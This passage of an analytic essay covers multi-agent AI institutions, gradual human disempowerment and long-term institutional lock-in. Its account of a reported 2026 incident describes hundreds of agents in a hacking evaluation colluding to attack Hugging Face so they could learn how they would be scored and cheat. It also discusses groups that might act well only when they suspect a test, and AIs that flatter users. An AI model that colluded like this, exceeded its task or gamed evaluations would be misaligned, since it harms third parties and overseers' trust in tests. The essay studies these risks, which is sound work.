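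Han's puzzles help distinguish the kinds of failure in Shen's organisations. A constraint that the manager leaves out of a programmer's instructions is like a card that is never shared, and better rules about information should help with that. But missing information can't explain every failure, because the safety document told every programmer what the system had to achieve and still helped only modestly on its own. Ignored objections are harder to deal with, because a program can check whether a worker copied a card correctly, but somebody has to judge whether a lending plan is unfair. A rule that admits only valid objections won't protect anyone if the agents who enforce it miss the same problems as the rest of the group.

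### The Hugging Face incident

Most of these experiments involve about ten agents with assigned roles. The July 2026 break-in that Törnberg recounts involved a much larger group, which formed unplanned during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

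Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test would score them. When it began, 533 agents had been communicating for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. In reasoning that Großmann quotes from METR's investigation, one agent noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue.

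The group was also fairly well organised. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active, and others took on specialised jobs. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful for the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached.

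We hope to find cooperation, division of labour and willingness to make sacrifices in a good institution, but here they served an aim that no human had set. A collective could have all the virtues that make it effective and still be unfriendly, much like the superorganisms Shulman described.

The incident is weaker evidence that well-behaved agents form badly behaved groups, because the agents may not have been well behaved before they met. Many were already trying to cheat by then. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model and roughly 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had no matched group of isolated agents, so nobody can say how many would have attacked a company on their own. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.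 Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Großmann describes several experiments that examine peer influence more directly. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a default opinion and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite one. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared cooperative goal and found that private communication sometimes led them to pursue conflicting aims, though agents that talked about colluding didn't always collude. Bajaj and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions. All three studies found group effects that a test of one agent would miss.

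### From laboratory groups to a superintelligence

The effects of rules are easier to study in groups of AI agents than in countries. Two countries with different constitutions also differ in their history, wealth and people, so it is hard to tell what the constitutions did. Törnberg points out that researchers can give the same AI models the same tasks and resources and change only the rules. They could compare groups that must review others' work before submitting their own with groups in which reviewing is voluntary, or reviewers who judge separately with reviewers who confer. They could also vary several rules at once to find out whether two useful rules interfere with each other.

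Törnberg wants such experiments to measure a group's abilities separately from whether it keeps to its assigned purpose. Shen's results show why, since the organisations would have looked successful to anyone who measured only business value. Researchers could measure ability by planting known errors in manuscripts and counting how many the group finds, and measure conduct by watching for unauthorised coordination. These experiments cannot establish whether the assigned purpose is legitimate.

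Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers with published rules and a public record of its decisions. Those who add to the reviewers' work must also do some reviewing. He presents the journal as an example of how people could program and observe such an institution, but gives no results from it yet.

Experiments can show that a group is unsafe much more easily than they can show that it is safe. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each model and arrangement about 30 times. A team that causes a disaster in 10 per cent of its runs would still complete 30 runs without one about 4 per cent of the time, so 30 clean runs rule out little more than failure rates above 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with similar confidence would take about three million clean runs. That many runs may be feasible for a small program, but not for a collective that governs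 a country.

The experiments also need someone who can recognise a bad result. Shen's crowdworkers could read a proposal and imagine what would happen if a bank adopted it, but people might be unable to do this for proposals from a system as far ahead of them as the one Rost imagines. The usual comparison with a single agent wouldn't help, because people might be unable to evaluate that agent's judgement either.

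Good behaviour in tests may also become weaker evidence as groups become more capable. The agents in the July incident tried hard to work out how the test would judge them and to make their cheating look legitimate. A more capable group might behave well whenever it suspected an experiment. None of these studies lasted long enough for a group to replace its members, improve its own models or change its purpose over several generations, so they provide almost no evidence about whether groups remain stable as they grow.

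Some findings seem more likely than others to apply to a superintelligence. Whether reviewers defer to their colleagues probably depends on how developers train them, so it could change with the next model, as could the advantage of one safety arrangement over another. Two other findings don't depend on how intelligent the agents are. An agent can't take account of a fact it hasn't received and can't infer from what it knows, and a group that carries on without its objectors will refuse less often than its members would alone.

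## Do institutions still serve people when AI does the work?

People who object to what an institution does have some power today because the institution needs them. Workers can strike, clerks can refuse to sign, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all these jobs, an institution could carry on without its human objectors and would have less reason to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen throughout society even if no AI seized power and no one intended harm. It says that people influence economies, cultures and states partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence comes from being needed, and the paper expects it to shrink as AI replaces human labour and thought.

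### Economies, cultures and states

An economy produces food and houses because people can pay for them, and most people can pay because an employer needs their work. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even a manager who regrets the change has a reason to make it. As wages disappear, businesses have less reason to make what former workers want. AI systems may also start to decide what companies buy from one another.

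Suppose people direct 95 per cent of all spending and AI systems direct the rest. If people's spending grows by 3 per cent a year and AI systems' spending grows by 20 per cent, then after 30 years people spend about 2.4 times as much as before but direct only 16 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, since people can become richer while their share shrinks. They also fear absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

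Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas have needed living followers to spread them. An idea that ruins its followers tends to die out. The Shakers, an American religious movement that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost vanished. If AI could write a movement's songs, preach its sermons and earn its money, the movement could flourish however badly it treated its human members. AI systems could also become an audience for one another's work, and ideas might then spread because they suit AI.

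States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks losing their money and obedience. With AI soldiers, AI officials and taxes from AI companies, it would risk much less. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI to draft and explain them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments could come to see human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

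*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how delegating decisions to AI could reinforce itself. Human deliberation looks slow beside an algorithm, so officials delegate more. With less practice, people become worse at judging the algorithm's decisions, which makes further delegation look more reasonable. Eventually nobody is competent to object, even though each step could be sensible for the official who takes it.

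Normally people use one of these systems to repair another. Voters can tax companies that hurt workers, and journalists can expose corrupt ministers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that failure in one system would also spread to the others. AI companies that pay most of the taxes could get the laws they want. Those laws could protect media that make human decision-making look outdated, and people who believed this would hand over still more work to AI. If a country's economy stopped serving people, the country could probably recover through politics, unless its politicians depended on the same companies.

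### States that live on oil

Rentier states offer a partial test, because their governments already get most of their money without needing their citizens' work. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a warning about governments that live on revenue from AI. Saudi Arabia, for example, grew rich on oil, doesn't tax its citizens' wages, and has no elected national parliament.

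Norway is an exception to this pattern, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s and has remained one. So income that doesn't depend on citizens may let a government ignore them, but it doesn't force the government to. Having strong institutions before the money arrives may matter a great deal. It is also hard to isolate oil's effect by comparing countries. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it had any oil revenue, and a badly run country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed.

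The Gulf states complicate the argument in another way. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they have few political rights, while citizens receive generous benefits. Being needed isn't enough to make a state serve someone. People whom the economy hardly needs can also live well if the state regards them as its own, which is mildly encouraging for a future in which nobody needs human labour. But the citizens' position depends on rulers who share their families, religion and language, and those rulers still need loyal people in the army and the police. An AI-run state might need nobody, so no oil state tests the most extreme form of the argument.

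### Would people still own everything?

A sceptical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may disappear but denies that people would become poor as a group. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50 per cent. People would have the money, so they would still decide what the economy produced. The paper also argues that people would still be the main audience for culture and that they have strong instincts against ideas that would kill them.

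This reply shows a gap in the spending example above, in which nobody owned the fast-growing part of the economy. Competition gives a company a reason to let AI make its decisions, but no obvious reason to let AI keep the profits. If two rival firms both automate everything, the more efficient one wins, and its shareholders can still collect the dividends.

But people can own something without controlling it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that capital won't protect people who can't understand or direct how it's used. English landowners had most of the country's wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they still lost their dominance to people who ran factories. Shareholders who can't follow their company's business have to trust its managers, and those managers might be AIs. The reply therefore assumes that owners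 can tell when their own AIs are serving them badly. It also assumes that courts will keep enforcing property rights, which becomes less certain once people have little to offer in exchange.

Even if the reply is right, it shows only that people who own something would be protected. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this, and concludes that automation would concentrate power in a small group of capital owners, executives and officials, and that states would lose their incentive to look after everyone else. The critic can't see how the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would lose power too if their AIs were honest with them, since they could see the danger coming and would be few enough to strike a deal. The critic guesses that a world where AI is technically aligned but all of humanity loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration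 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That is a serious objection to the claim that everybody would lose control. It does little to show that institutions would stay friendly, since a state that serves thirty people and ignores eight billion has failed. Votes might protect the rest, but only if officials carry out what voters choose and the few who control the AI can't refuse. In the past, a ruler who cancelled an election had to find people willing to enforce the decision.

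The critic also objects that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. A ten-year-old shouldn't make a family's big financial decisions, and adults might one day be in a similar position compared with well-aligned AI. The objection is fair against any account that treats every delegated decision as a loss. A patient who lets a surgeon choose the operation hasn't lost much power if she can still refuse it and find another surgeon. The important questions are whether people can take decisions back and whether they would know when they should.

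In the most convincing version of the opposing view that the critic could construct, AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. About 20 companies compete to sell them. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they come to see no harm in an AI using some resources for its own projects. People who want honest AI are more cautious and deploy fewer AIs, so their share of the economy shrinks. The critic found this version more persuasive than expected. The situation may not last, however, because people could set millions of AIs to work on alignment, and those AIs would either fix the remaining faults or turn out to be much more dangerous than anyone had thought.

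### A loyal adviser for everyone

Perhaps each person could have an AI delegate that looks after their interests, reads the contracts they can't understand, and warns them when a new law would weaken their position. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, written by one of them, explains why delegates wouldn't be enough.

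Companies and states would have advisers too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but they are human, and a clever individual sometimes outwits them. An adviser running on a cheap model may have no such chance against one running on a company's best hardware. AI might also help companies more than people, because a company's thinking is currently split among many people, who lose information and disagree. The essay suggests that it would be easier to "upload Google" than to upload a person.

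Coordination is another difficulty. If a company overcharges a million customers by £10 each, it gains £10 million, and no single customer has much reason to fight. The company's AIs all work for the company, while the customers' AIs work for a million people with different priorities. A commenter on the essay replied that personal AIs might coordinate much better than human negotiators do. This seems plausible for simple cases. A million advisers could arrange a joint lawsuit in an afternoon if all their users wanted the same refund, but they would find it harder to agree on a tax system.

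Another commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate in something like a giant parliament. The essay concludes that people need a state that aims to empower its citizens. Both solutions depend on a government that is already friendly enough to build the system and leave it alone. AI advisers could help keep such a government honest, but they can't easily create one, and they would have to remain loyal to their users even though a company or a state had trained them.

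### Could people change course in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends postponing most work on the problem because a gradual process leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem better once it has begun, and they will have stronger AI to help them. But by the time a power-seeking AI or a group of human plotters reveals itself, it may be too late to react.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people will respond to disempowerment by AI whether or not anyone plans a response. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although societies usually fight about changes this large. How people interpret a technology can matter as much as what it does. Just as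 a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, a belief that AI is about to take away people's power could cause protests, bans or wars before AI is able to take it. Jedlička calls this kind of social break a "social singularity". He expects reversals and sudden jumps, with countries moving at different speeds.

He is surely right that people won't watch passively. But his historical reasoning draws on societies where opponents could withhold something others needed, such as their labor. A general strike works because it stops the economy. Public anger may be greatest after millions of people have lost their jobs, when a strike could no longer do that. So his argument is better evidence that people will resist than that late resistance will succeed.

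People may also struggle to recognise when to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of weapons could decline in steps too small to notice until people had already ceded their authority. For instance, officers might approve every strike an AI recommended long before anyone formally gave the AI permission to fire. Kulveit and colleagues suggest protections that governments could introduce early, including taxes on AI revenue and a requirement that people oversee certain decisions. A country that adopted these measures alone might lose business to its rivals, so they would probably need international agreement.

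### Attempts to measure it

If early action matters, people need a way to measure how much influence they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic activity, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how far lawmakers rely on it. These figures would be useful, but they measure how much people delegate to AI, which isn't always a loss of influence. A parliament that often used AI to check its arithmetic could appear to have lost more influence than one that occasionally used AI to decide whom to arrest.

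*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, because following advice isn't harmful in itself. Relying on an AI is harmful when it distorts people's picture of reality, or leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own or act in ways that don't fit their values. Competition could extend the problem to society as a whole, because teams of people and AIs that work faster than people alone could take over important work even if the teams express values that the people in them wouldn't endorse.

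A mathematical paper, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), defines an index for one person and one AI adviser. In simplified notation, it is

disempowerment = V(alone) − V(with the adviser).

V(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals with no adviser. V(with the adviser) is how well they can expect to achieve those same goals after relying on it for some time. If Ann could have secured 100 by herself and can now expect only 70, the index is 30. A helpful adviser lowers the index. Calculating it requires an estimate of how Ann would have managed alone, which is difficult to make after years of dependence. The model also leaves out cases where the adviser changes what she wants.

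*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for the influence of humanity as a whole, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a great deal). It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. That is the right distinction for anyone worried about correcting mistakes, since a low score this year might be reversible. The scale doesn't specify how influence is shared, so a world in which ten people decide everything could get the same score as a democracy. Choosing a score also requires judging which decisions matter. No government can yet use any of these measures to tell that it is approaching the point where it can't turn back.

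### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Replacing human staff with AI would remove one of the reasons institutions serve people and one of the main reasons they change. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials stopped supporting them, but AI staff with the right goals would never withdraw their support. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by such AIs could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

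The argument assumes AI that can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that people have learned to give such AI the goals they intend. The institution would not need superintelligence. If it controlled most of the world's economic and military power, it could ban less trustworthy AIs, so its own wouldn't need to outperform them. Its alignment problem would therefore be easier than the one companies face when they race one another, though it is still unsolved.

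Old institutions often lose track of what their founders meant. For example, people can't ask the writers of the Bible about genetic engineering. A future institution could consult stored minds, either emulations of its founders or AIs that had discussed the founders' aims with them in detail.

The stored minds would have to survive unchanged. Digital error correction makes accidental changes extremely rare by storing extra information and repairing any part that doesn't match. The simplest method is a majority vote between copies, like the one that made errors rarer in Hugh's tree. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of eleven copies is wrong about once in two billion cases. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

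A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread copies around the world. If it had ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and rebuilt any lost site within a year, it would lose all ten in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would then be a serious threat. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe for humanity this century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better, because it could run on nuclear power through years of darkened skies and would be immune to disease.

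Deliberate attacks are a political problem. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. An institution that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and it could watch its own population closely. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that in 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use cost about $10 an hour. At that price, giving everyone a full-time AI observer would cost about $88,000 per person each year. The price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold every decade, and two more decades at that rate would reduce the annual cost to about $2,400 per person.

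Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storing information and preventing disruption. They are less sure that AIs which keep learning would keep the same goals, although they suspect that resets, testing and supervision could prevent nearly all drift. They consider a million years on Earth easier than a trillion years, because an institution on Earth could stop all progress. A trillion-year institution would have to leave the solar system and might meet a more powerful alien civilisation. They claim that such stability is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. They point out that a society with a small, fixed chance of entering a permanent state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, the society would have a 63 per cent chance of entering one within a thousand years.

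A stable institution could protect a ban on dangerous weapons or a list of human rights, and some stability may be necessary to stop a tyrant from making tyranny permanent. If the institution's goals were bad, the same stability would preserve them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also secure itself for a few decades at first, then extend that period as people grew more confident about what they wanted.

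This design works only if the approved sources of change still work. An institution could guard a voting system perfectly while voters got all their information from its AIs and no longer understood what they were voting on. It would count every ballot and obey every result, yet people might have no practical way to discover that its goals were wrong. The best time to check that votes, courts and other means of correction have real effects is before anyone makes them permanent, while the institution still depends on enough people for their refusal to matter.
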